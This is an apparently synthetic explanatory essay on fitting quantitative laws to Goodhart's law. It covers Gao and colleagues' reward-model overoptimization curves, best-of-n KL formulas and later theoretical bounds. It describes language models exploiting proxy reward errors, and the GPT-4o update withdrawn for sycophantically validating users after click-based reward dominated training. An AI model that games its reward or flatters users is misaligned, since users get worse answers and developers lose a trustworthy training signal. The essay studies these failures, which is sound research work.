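# Turning Qualitative Alignment Frameworks into Quantitative Predictions with Fitted Parameters

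## What qualitative frameworks leave open, and what a fitted parameter adds

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers and users actually want. Much of its theory consists of qualitative frameworks, which are sets of concepts and claims that give the direction or kind of an effect but not its size. Several of these frameworks have lasted because they assume little, but for the same reason they do not give numerical predictions. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to add such predictions. They choose a measurable quantity and a functional form (the type of curve they assume links two quantities), then estimate the curve's coefficients, or fitted parameters, from experiments.

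The main example is Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure in machine learning is a proxy, a score that a computer can calculate easily and that stands in for a goal it cannot score directly. For example, a developer who wants helpful answers cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they train the system to raise a score that has so far risen with helpfulness. According to the law, with enough optimization, a higher score will no longer mean more helpful answers.

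### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits this warning into four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first described in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In each case, someone picks or produces things with a high value of the proxy M, hoping they also have a high value of the goal G.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy. If the proxy M equals G plus noise, the candidates with the highest M rank there partly because of G and partly because of noise, so their G will predictably be lower than their M. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6 feet 3.

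In extremal Goodhart, selecting on a proxy leads to a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A liking for sugar led human ancestors to nourishing food when sugar was scarce, but it makes people ill now that sugar is everywhere. Manheim and Garrabrant say this failure can happen because people learned too simple a relationship from a narrow range of cases, or because the relationship itself changes past some boundary.

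Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher who alters a pupil's marks can raise them without improving the pupil's learning.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

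These definitions are weaker than the slogan. The original post points out that under regressional Goodhart alone, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, though it turns out less good than it looked. One response, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, concludes that the regressional kind is not really Goodhart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which builds on the taxonomy, states explicitly that the mechanisms do not imply that every proxy turns harmful or that stronger optimization always lowers the target. The taxonomy therefore establishes that a proxy can fail, and how, but it does not specify the optimization pressure at which failure begins or estimate the damage.

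### Existence, direction and size

An existence claim is the weakest kind of claim about proxies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves one, called Goldilocks' law. Under certain conditions, however little information the designer gives about the true reward, some proxy lets an agent beat today's level of performance if its capabilities are constrained enough. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer would still want to know how tight the constraints must be.

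A claim of direction adds that more optimization makes things better or worse. Anyone who makes such a claim is assuming something about how the proxy's errors are distributed, even if they don't state it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the gap between proxy and goal as a random error and studies what happens as selection keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of top scorers. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. If the tail is moderately heavy, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero within the selected group, and further optimization is useless. If it is heavier, the correlation becomes negative and further optimization makes the goal worse.

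A claim of size gives a quantity or a threshold. For the regressional case, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the size of the shortfall when the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed. When the proxy exceeds its average, the share of the excess that reflects the goal is, on average, the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Half of the apparent gain is real if the variances are equal, and a tenth is real if the noise has nine times the goal's variance. The presence of noise is enough to predict a shortfall, but predicting its size requires measuring the ratio of the variances and assuming that both distributions are normal.

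### Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Gao and colleagues measured Goodhart's law in language models (the systems behind chatbots) trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear early example. The researchers applied RLHF, in three steps, to a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts.

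1. People read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on the choices. This is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a post and a summary into a single score.
3. The first model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

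The reward model's score is the proxy reward, the number that training increases. This score already depends on a fitted curve. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(difference)). If A scores one point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 percent. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The human feedback used to fit it is also noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons.

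Stiennon and colleagues then trained a range of models against an early version of the reward model, varying the amount of optimization, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people preferred. This regime, in which more proxy reward brings less of the goal, is called overoptimization.

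Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a similar failure in a commercial product. OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model validated nearly anything users told it. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and during training that part overpowered the rest, while the offline benchmarks looked good. Anyone who knew Goodhart's law could have anticipated this failure, but could not have used the law to calculate how much weight on the clicks was too much.

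### Best-of-n and a scale for optimization pressure

To say how much optimization is too much, researchers need a scale for optimization pressure. The simplest case to analyze is best-of-n, which involves no further training. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. Optimization pressure is zero at n = 1 and increases with n.

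The usual scale is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, one samples many answers from the optimized model, divides each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a special case in which the optimized model samples from the starting model until an answer falls in some approved set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the chance that a single sample lands in the set, so 10 nats corresponds to a set that the starting model hits about once in 22,000 tries.

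For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting model can be derived from ranks. Each possible answer gets a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward, scaled so that the starting model's ranks are spread evenly. All n samples rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 before selection. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the winner's density, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the winner, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

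The formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, for n = 1,000, and 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10.0 nats, for n = 60,000. Using sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats, which is why developers who want strong optimization turn to reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, a quantitative estimate that a developer could act on.

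The formula assumes, though, that the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats. Researchers often treated it as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward model prefers 1. The optimized model can do no more than always output 1, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. They give the condition for accuracy as n² times the probability of the most likely answer being far below one. At n = 60,000, each answer's probability must therefore be well under one in 3.6 billion. Answers of a few paragraphs usually meet this condition, but one-word answers don't.

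### Four choices, and where the assumptions come in

Anyone who wants a number out of a qualitative framework has to decide four things.

The first thing a qualitative framework leaves open is what to measure. Goodhart's law can be stated without defining the "goal", but an experiment needs a score for it. Stiennon and colleagues paid people to judge, which is slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the people with a large reward model, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They treat its score, the gold reward, as the truth, and smaller reward models trained on its labels supply the proxy reward. This assumes that a small model fails to match a large one in much the same way that a reward model fails to match human beings. Gao and colleagues concede that their setup also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people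 really intend.

The measure of pressure or scale comes next, and might be KL divergence, the number of samples, training steps or model size. Equal values of the measure may not mean equal pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without adding pressure.

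Researchers also have to choose a functional form. Gao and colleagues tried several and chose curves that rise, peak and fall, each with two coefficients. Anyone who uses such a curve beyond the data assumes that its shape continues there. Researchers can sometimes test this assumption. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so the curve was an advance prediction of the later results. A form can also come from theory, as with the two bell curves above, but it then depends on the theory's assumptions.

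Finally, estimating the coefficients takes judgment. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of curves that relate performance to size, warns that the fitting algorithm, loss function, starting values and validation method can all significantly change a study's conclusions. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) tabulates these details paper by paper, and several of the papers specify neither how they fitted their curves nor what loss they minimized.

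Numbers that come from expert judgement differ from fitted parameters. A forecaster might put the chance that some oversight method fails at 20 percent, and a risk model might multiply that figure by five others. The estimate can be sensible, especially if the forecaster has a good record, but it expresses a belief, and nobody can rerun an experiment and find that it should have been 35 percent. A fitted coefficient is estimated from data that could have come out otherwise, and the distance between the curve and the data shows how badly it misses. The distinction is less clean than this suggests, because the choice of functional form is often a judgement call, and a coefficient reported to three decimal places may still depend on that choice.

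Goodhart's law does not assume a gold reward model, KL divergence or a particular curve. Fitting it, or a similar framework, can add such assumptions, and each resulting prediction should be checked for whether it depends on them. OpenAI's figure of 10 nats clearly depends on one, since it applies to reinforcement learning and does not carry over to best-of-n. The claim that quality rises and then falls requires fewer assumptions, and Gao and colleagues observed this pattern under both methods.

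## The reward-model experiments that gave Goodhart's law coefficients

Fitting a curve to this rise and fall requires accurate gold scores for many reward models at many levels of optimization. The differences are small and only show up in averages over many answers, so Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of people.

### The synthetic setup

The experiment copies the setting of InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 language models to follow written instructions, and uses that project's gold reward model. The policy, the model that writes the answers, had already learned to imitate human answers. It has 1.2 billion parameters in the main runs.

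The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way. They set aside 10 percent for checking and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The training data showed which answer won each pair, but not the gold scores. The researchers then optimized the policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They optimized either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

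These labels are less noisy than human ones because the gold model always labels a given comparison the same way. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but abandoned this method because the results were noisier.

A reward model's score has no natural zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves every comparison unchanged. So the researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 means an average gain of one standard deviation over the starting policy.

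Researchers can reuse one large pool of answers per prompt to estimate the best-of-n gold score for every n smaller than the pool. They rank the pool by proxy reward, calculate how often each answer would rank first among all possible groups of n, and average the gold scores using those frequencies as weights.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" first, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the top-ranked one was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. The same sentence ranked first among 1,000 answers, but among 30,000 the top answer was one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

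Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried a different way to measure overoptimization without having people score the policies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models could share the same mistakes. In the gold-model design, the model that scores the policies also supplies the proxy's training labels, so any disagreement between the two is by definition the proxy's error.

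### Why the horizontal axis is a square root

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and starting policies. They took this from Bai and colleagues, who had noticed that reward rises roughly linearly with √KL.

Suppose training changes the starting policy by a small step of size ε. The KL divergence is zero at the start and cannot be negative, so the start is a minimum. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the step, so KL grows like ε². The reward is probably not at a maximum or minimum there, because nobody has optimized the policy for it yet, so it changes in proportion to ε. Reward therefore grows like √KL.

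This argument covers only small changes. Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed within that range. The argument does not explain a curve that bends and comes back down.

### The two laws

For best-of-n, the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. Each method has its own α and β, which can also differ between reward models. In both laws, α drives the rise and β the fall, and Gao and colleagues connect them to different Goodhart categories. In the best-of-n law, α is the slope at the start. In the reinforcement learning law, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where log d is zero.

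With these formulas, one can calculate where optimization should stop. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero gives the location of the peak, d*, and putting d* back into the law gives its height:

d* = α/2β, with height α²/4β

(The caption to the paper's chart of predicted maximum scores gives α/2β, which is the location of the peak and not the score there.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

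d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd*

The height is this simple because, at the peak, the bracket α − β log d equals β.

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold reward under the best-of-n law peaks at 1, at d* = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats).

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
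| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

A developer with these coefficients should stop at about 147 samples. Going on to 1,000 loses little of the gain, but going to 60,000 loses a third of it, and at 24 million the answers are no better than the starting policy's. If β were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and at twice the d, so the best n would be 24 million. An error in β therefore changes the best n far more than the best d.

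With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, again made up, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d* = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The gain there is 0.2 × 7.4, or about 1.5. It falls to zero when log d = α/β = 3, at d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats. This curve falls more slowly than the best-of-n one. Its gain always reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with exactly four times for best-of-n.

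The peak of the reinforcement learning law is harder to locate because the formula for its position has β inside an exponential. Lowering β by 10 percent, from 0.2 to 0.18, moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats. The same percentage reduction moves the best-of-n peak by only about 23 percent in nats. The peak's height is less sensitive to β, rising by about a quarter for reinforcement learning and by 11 percent for best-of-n.

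### What was an advance prediction and what was not

The best-of-n law passed the more demanding test, which was to predict results up to n = 60,000 in advance. Gao and colleagues had fitted the curve's coefficients only to results up to n = 1,000, and judging by their plot, the new results agreed with it.

The test extrapolated to sixty times as many samples, but this increased d by only 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16. Gold reward can still change a lot over that range. In the made-up example above, it falls by almost a third, so a curve that levelled off would have been badly wrong.

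The values of d are less certain at large n, because the researchers calculated them with the formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be only an upper bound. If the answer with the highest proxy reward has a one in a thousand chance of coming up in a single sample, the true KL divergence at n = 60,000 is only about 6.9 nats, not 10. This doesn't affect the advance prediction, because each n has exactly one calculated d, so the law still predicts the gold reward at a given n. But the right-hand end of the curve is harder to interpret as a true distance from the starting policy.

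The test of the reinforcement learning law was weaker. The 2023 conference version of the paper adds that Gao and colleagues chose the law's form after seeing the entire data set. They then fitted its coefficients to the low-KL data and checked how well the curve predicted the rest. This tested the coefficients, but not the form, on data that had not been used to choose them.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that one of the rejected forms, d(α − β log(1 + d)), was dropped because it extrapolated substantially worse. Since extrapolation was used to choose the form, the chosen form's good extrapolation is partly a result of that choice.

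Gao and colleagues had a reason to want an alternative to the law they kept, because its slope, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero. This contradicts the small-step argument for using √KL, which implies a finite slope at the start. They accept that the law probably does not hold near the origin. Replacing the 1 in the rejected form with a fitted number would have made that form more flexible but added a third coefficient.

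They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which has a finite slope at the origin but again needs a third coefficient, γ. The best fits had small values of γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d. The power law is then approximately d((α − β) − βγ log d), which is the law they kept, with the coefficients renamed. When γ = 1, the power law is exactly the best-of-n law. The two laws are therefore less arbitrary than they look, because both belong to one family of curves and differ in how quickly the penalty on distance grows. The paper does not explain why γ should be 1 for best-of-n and almost 0 for the other method.

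### How the coefficients move with the size of the reward model

The law would be of limited use if developers had to overoptimize against every new reward model to find its coefficients. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in the coefficients across proxy reward models of different sizes, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons.

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size and only β had to vary. Under both methods, β fell as the reward model grew. With α fixed, a smaller β means that the gold reward peaks after more optimization and at a higher value. The researchers could use these trends to calculate the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

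However, they estimated these trends after the fact, from the same models the trends describe. They don't mention a test of leaving out one size and predicting its coefficients from the others, so the trends lack the kind of support the best-of-n law has.

Gao and colleagues excluded two proxy reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because they did barely better than chance at picking the preferred answer and their results were off the trend. The exclusion is easy to defend, because a reward model that has learned almost nothing gives the policy almost nothing to optimize. But it also means that the smooth trend starts at a threshold, and the trend cannot be used to find that threshold.

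If β keeps falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the proxy's size, it must eventually reach zero, which in the laws would mean that overoptimization never happens. Either the trend must bend before then or the laws must stop applying. The experiments could not test this because the largest proxy is already half the size of the gold model. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues add that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Some of the improvement at 3 billion parameters may therefore come from the proxy's resemblance to this particular gold model, and a developer using human judges could not count on that part.

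There is less evidence on the effect of policy size. The researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters using a 12-million-parameter proxy, and found similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The researchers had expected it to exploit the proxy's errors sooner, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, because a curve with two coefficients can fit two points exactly.

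### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

Developers often add a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The policy's reward is then the proxy reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the starting policy, which discourages it from drifting too far. One might hope that the penalty also improves answers at any given KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using KL penalties of different strengths, and found that the curves of gold reward against KL divergence overlapped. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but an unpenalized run stopped at the same point would have earned the same gold reward. The penalty did increase the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their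 other runs.

Bai and colleagues had come close to the same practice. Their penalty was the KL divergence multiplied by 0.001. Since the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected it might be unnecessary.

Gao and colleagues are less confident in this finding than in their others. In the comments on Gao's Alignment Forum post announcing the paper, one of them said that the finding is based on seeing the gold curves overlap and that it is sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. In another reply, Gao and colleagues said that some other settings had not produced the effect, although it had also appeared in other environments.

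Another reader of the post pointed out that if penalized and early-stopped policies get different proxy scores at the same distance, they are different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally. The reader argued that their gold scores would diverge as proxies improve, because a policy that scored higher on a proxy closely matching the gold model would also score higher on the gold model. One of the researchers guessed that penalized runs need many more training steps to reach the same distance, and that something odd happens in those extra steps. PPO also has a built-in penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the policy. This penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit one, and the researchers do not know why.

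The result does not prove that KL penalties are useless. It applies to one algorithm, mostly at default settings, and the same researchers have seen it fail under other settings.

### Proxy scores and the amount of data

Proxy reward was harder to model than gold reward. Plotted against d, the best-of-n proxy scores look almost linear but curve slightly, and a linear fit did not work well. Gao and colleagues also fitted the forms used for gold reward to proxy scores at low KL and extended the curves, but the real scores were systematically higher than predicted for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They left modeling proxy reward to future work.

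This limits how developers can use the laws. During ordinary training, the proxy reward is the only score available at every step, so developers would want to infer the gold reward from it. That would require reliable curves for both scores, but the experiments produced one only for the gold reward, which developers normally cannot see.

Training on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, as expected, but α and β did not follow a clean trend with the amount of data, as they had with reward-model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Larger proxies did not need substantially less data to pass this threshold, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the researchers allow that the result may be an artifact of their setup. Repeating the data helped little. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss (the average penalty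 for wrong or underconfident predictions) of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged across sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

The researchers hoped that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. A developer could then predict robustness from the loss alone. They found only weak evidence that equal loss meant equal robustness.

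In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) again studied the effect of the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold reward each trained proxy could reach with any n up to 8,192. They found that this peak follows a + b√(log M), with fitted coefficients a and b.

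For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the curve in √(log M) explains 99.2 percent of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80 percent for a curve in √M and 57 percent for a straight line in M. The returns to data therefore diminish very quickly. Doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 only raises √(log M) from 3.55 to 3.65. The evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve in plain log M explains 99.0 percent of the variance for this proxy, and the statistical test could not distinguish the two, because √(log M) only ranges from 2.53 to 3.55 in the experiment and the curves have nearly the same shape over that range. For the larger proxies, the tests did favor the square root.

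Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for it. Suppose the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the others. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies, on average, no more than about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The gain from optimization therefore cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A second argument caps the gain at σ√(2K) when the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, which gives another reason for the square root on the axis of the original laws. The lower of the two caps applies, so moving much beyond log(pM) nats should bring no further benefit.

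Their experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covers two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts and not from the number of comparisons. The theory also doesn't predict overoptimization. It assumes the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing against such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward, so the caps produce a curve that flattens but never falls. Aouad and colleagues therefore give a law for how the height of the peak depends on data, but not for how β does.

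## What the curve's shape and coefficients mean in theory

Gao and colleagues link their coefficient α to regressional Goodhart, the shortfall caused by noise in the proxy, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart, the proxy's failure on unfamiliar answers. If they are right, a developer could use a fitted curve to diagnose a reward model as well as to decide when to stop optimizing.

### What independent noise predicts

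When the proxy M is the goal G plus independent noise, and G and the noise are both normally distributed, the share of a high score that comes from the goal depends only on the variances of G and the noise. To derive that share, we measure each quantity from its average and write a for the goal's variance and b for the noise's.

Let s = a/(a + b), and split the goal into sM and a remainder, W = G − sM. The covariance of W with M is a − s(a + b), which is zero. For quantities that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so W averages zero whatever the proxy score. This leaves the regressional identity:

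average of G given M = M × a/(a + b)

If the goal's variance is 1 and the noise's is 0.25, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to an average of 0.8 extra points of gold reward. Answers that score 3 points above the mean on the proxy are therefore 2.4 points better than the mean on average, and the other 0.6 points come from noise.

On average, the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation in this example is √1.25, or about 1.12, so best-of-1,000 gains 3.6 points of proxy reward and 2.9 points of gold reward. At n = 60,000, the gains are about 4.8 and 3.8. The gap between the two scores widens, but gold reward keeps rising because s is always positive.

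Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version in which the noise can have any smooth distribution confined to a narrow range, as long as the goal is normally distributed. Gold reward cannot decline in either version, yet in their experiments it rose and then fell as proxy reward increased. They conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

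"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the eventual fall in gold reward. As optimization moves the policy away from the answers the reward model was trained on, the link between proxy and gold reward weakens. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. On this view, β falls as reward models get larger because larger models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

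The experiments provide little evidence about causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, selecting for length raises the proxy without improving quality, just as selecting for noise does. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the laws may not hold for models that can.

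### Problems with reading α and β as causes

The regressional shortfall is how much faster proxy reward rises than gold reward. Calculating it from α also requires the slope of the proxy curve, which Gao and colleagues could not fit satisfactorily. Under best-of-n, the proxy scores bend slightly downward as d grows, while normally distributed scores would bend slightly upward, from 1.30 standard deviations per unit of d at n = 10 to 1.33 at n = 1,000. So the proxy scores don't quite match the normal distributions assumed in the identity either.

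Another problem with the reinforcement learning law is that its α depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats multiplies every d by about 1.2. The law keeps its form, but the new α is (α + β log 1.2)/1.2, so it depends on the old β as well as the old α. With the made-up coefficients from the previous section, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the new α is 0.53, while a true slope of 0.6 would become 0.50. The amount of regressional Goodhart shouldn't depend on the choice between bits and nats. The best-of-n law doesn't have this problem, because its α is a true slope.

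The most serious difficulty is identifiability, meaning whether the data can single out one cause among rivals that fit equally well. Suppose a proxy matches the goal exactly, except that a flaw adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, chosen at random regardless of quality. If the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average gold gain under best-of-n is:

| n | Gold gain (standard deviations) |
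|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 |

With 150 samples, usually none is flawed, and the proxy picks the truly best one. With 1,000, there is usually at least one flawed answer, and the proxy picks it regardless of its quality. With 100,000, there are about a hundred, and the proxy picks the best of those. Up to n = 3,000, the results look like ordinary overoptimization. The error is independent noise, which makes it regressional by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, although someone who looked only at the highest proxy scores might call it extremal. A positive β therefore doesn't show that the cause is extremal.

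If the proxy's noise is independent of quality, better answers are more likely to get high proxy scores. Best-of-n favors answers with high proxy scores, so the average gold reward cannot fall below the starting policy's, whatever the noise's distribution, although the noise can eliminate the whole gain. The best-of-n law, however, predicts that the gold score will fall below the starting policy's once d exceeds α/β. A gold score reliably below that level would show that the proxy's errors are related to quality.

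Gao and colleagues used their interpretation to make a prediction about retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds of reinforcement learning. They assume that α and β stay the same in each round and that distances add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds then gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining leaves the α term unchanged, so on this reading it has no effect on regressional Goodhart. The gain from retraining is βd log k. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single round that stops at the peak gains about 1.5, and four rounds over the same distance would gain about 3.5.

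They did not test this prediction. It cannot hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit. Assuming a constant α is also questionable, since fresh comparisons might reduce the noise as well.

### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derive that no optimization method can raise the average reward above the starting policy's average, μ, by more than σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of the starting policy's rewards.

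1. Take any function f that assigns a number to each answer. Its average under the optimized policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. To see why, reweight the starting policy's answers by e^f and rescale the weights so that they add up to one. The optimized policy's KL divergence from this new distribution equals K, minus the average of f under the optimized policy, plus the logarithm just mentioned. The inequality follows because no KL divergence is negative.
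2. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the answer's reward and t is any positive number. The average of f under the optimized policy is then t times the gain.
3. If the starting policy's rewards are normally distributed, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). So t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t, so choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and their sum is σ√(2K).

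Therefore

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

which is about 1.41σ times d.

Best-of-n comes close to this ceiling when the proxy is perfect. At n = 1,000, the KL divergence is about 5.9 nats and the ceiling is about 3.4 standard deviations, and the gain for normally distributed rewards is about 3.2.

This argument works at any distance, unlike the small-step argument for using √KL. Aouad and colleagues say it explains the square-root growth in the original laws, but that claim is a little strong, because the gain need not grow at the same rate as its ceiling. At 100 nats, for example, the ceiling is 14 standard deviations, but a reinforcement learning run that uses its KL divergence inefficiently could gain far less.

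The loss also cannot exceed σ√(2K), by the same argument applied to −R. Both fitted laws eventually exceed this limit because their penalties grow faster than d. With the made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, the best-of-n law predicts a loss above the limit beyond about 93 nats, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ samples to reach. The reinforcement learning law also exceeds the limit on gains very close to the origin, where its slope becomes infinite. Neither violation matters in practice, but they show that the laws are approximations over a limited range.

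### Where the tails matter

Only the third step depends on the distribution of rewards, and it fails if very high rewards are even moderately more common than under a bell curve. If the probability of exceeding a given reward falls exponentially as the reward rises, the best of 1,000 answers is about 6.5 standard deviations above average, nearly twice the ceiling, and the gain grows roughly in proportion to KL divergence instead of its square root. If rewards are confined to a fixed range, the argument always works with half the width of the range in place of σ.

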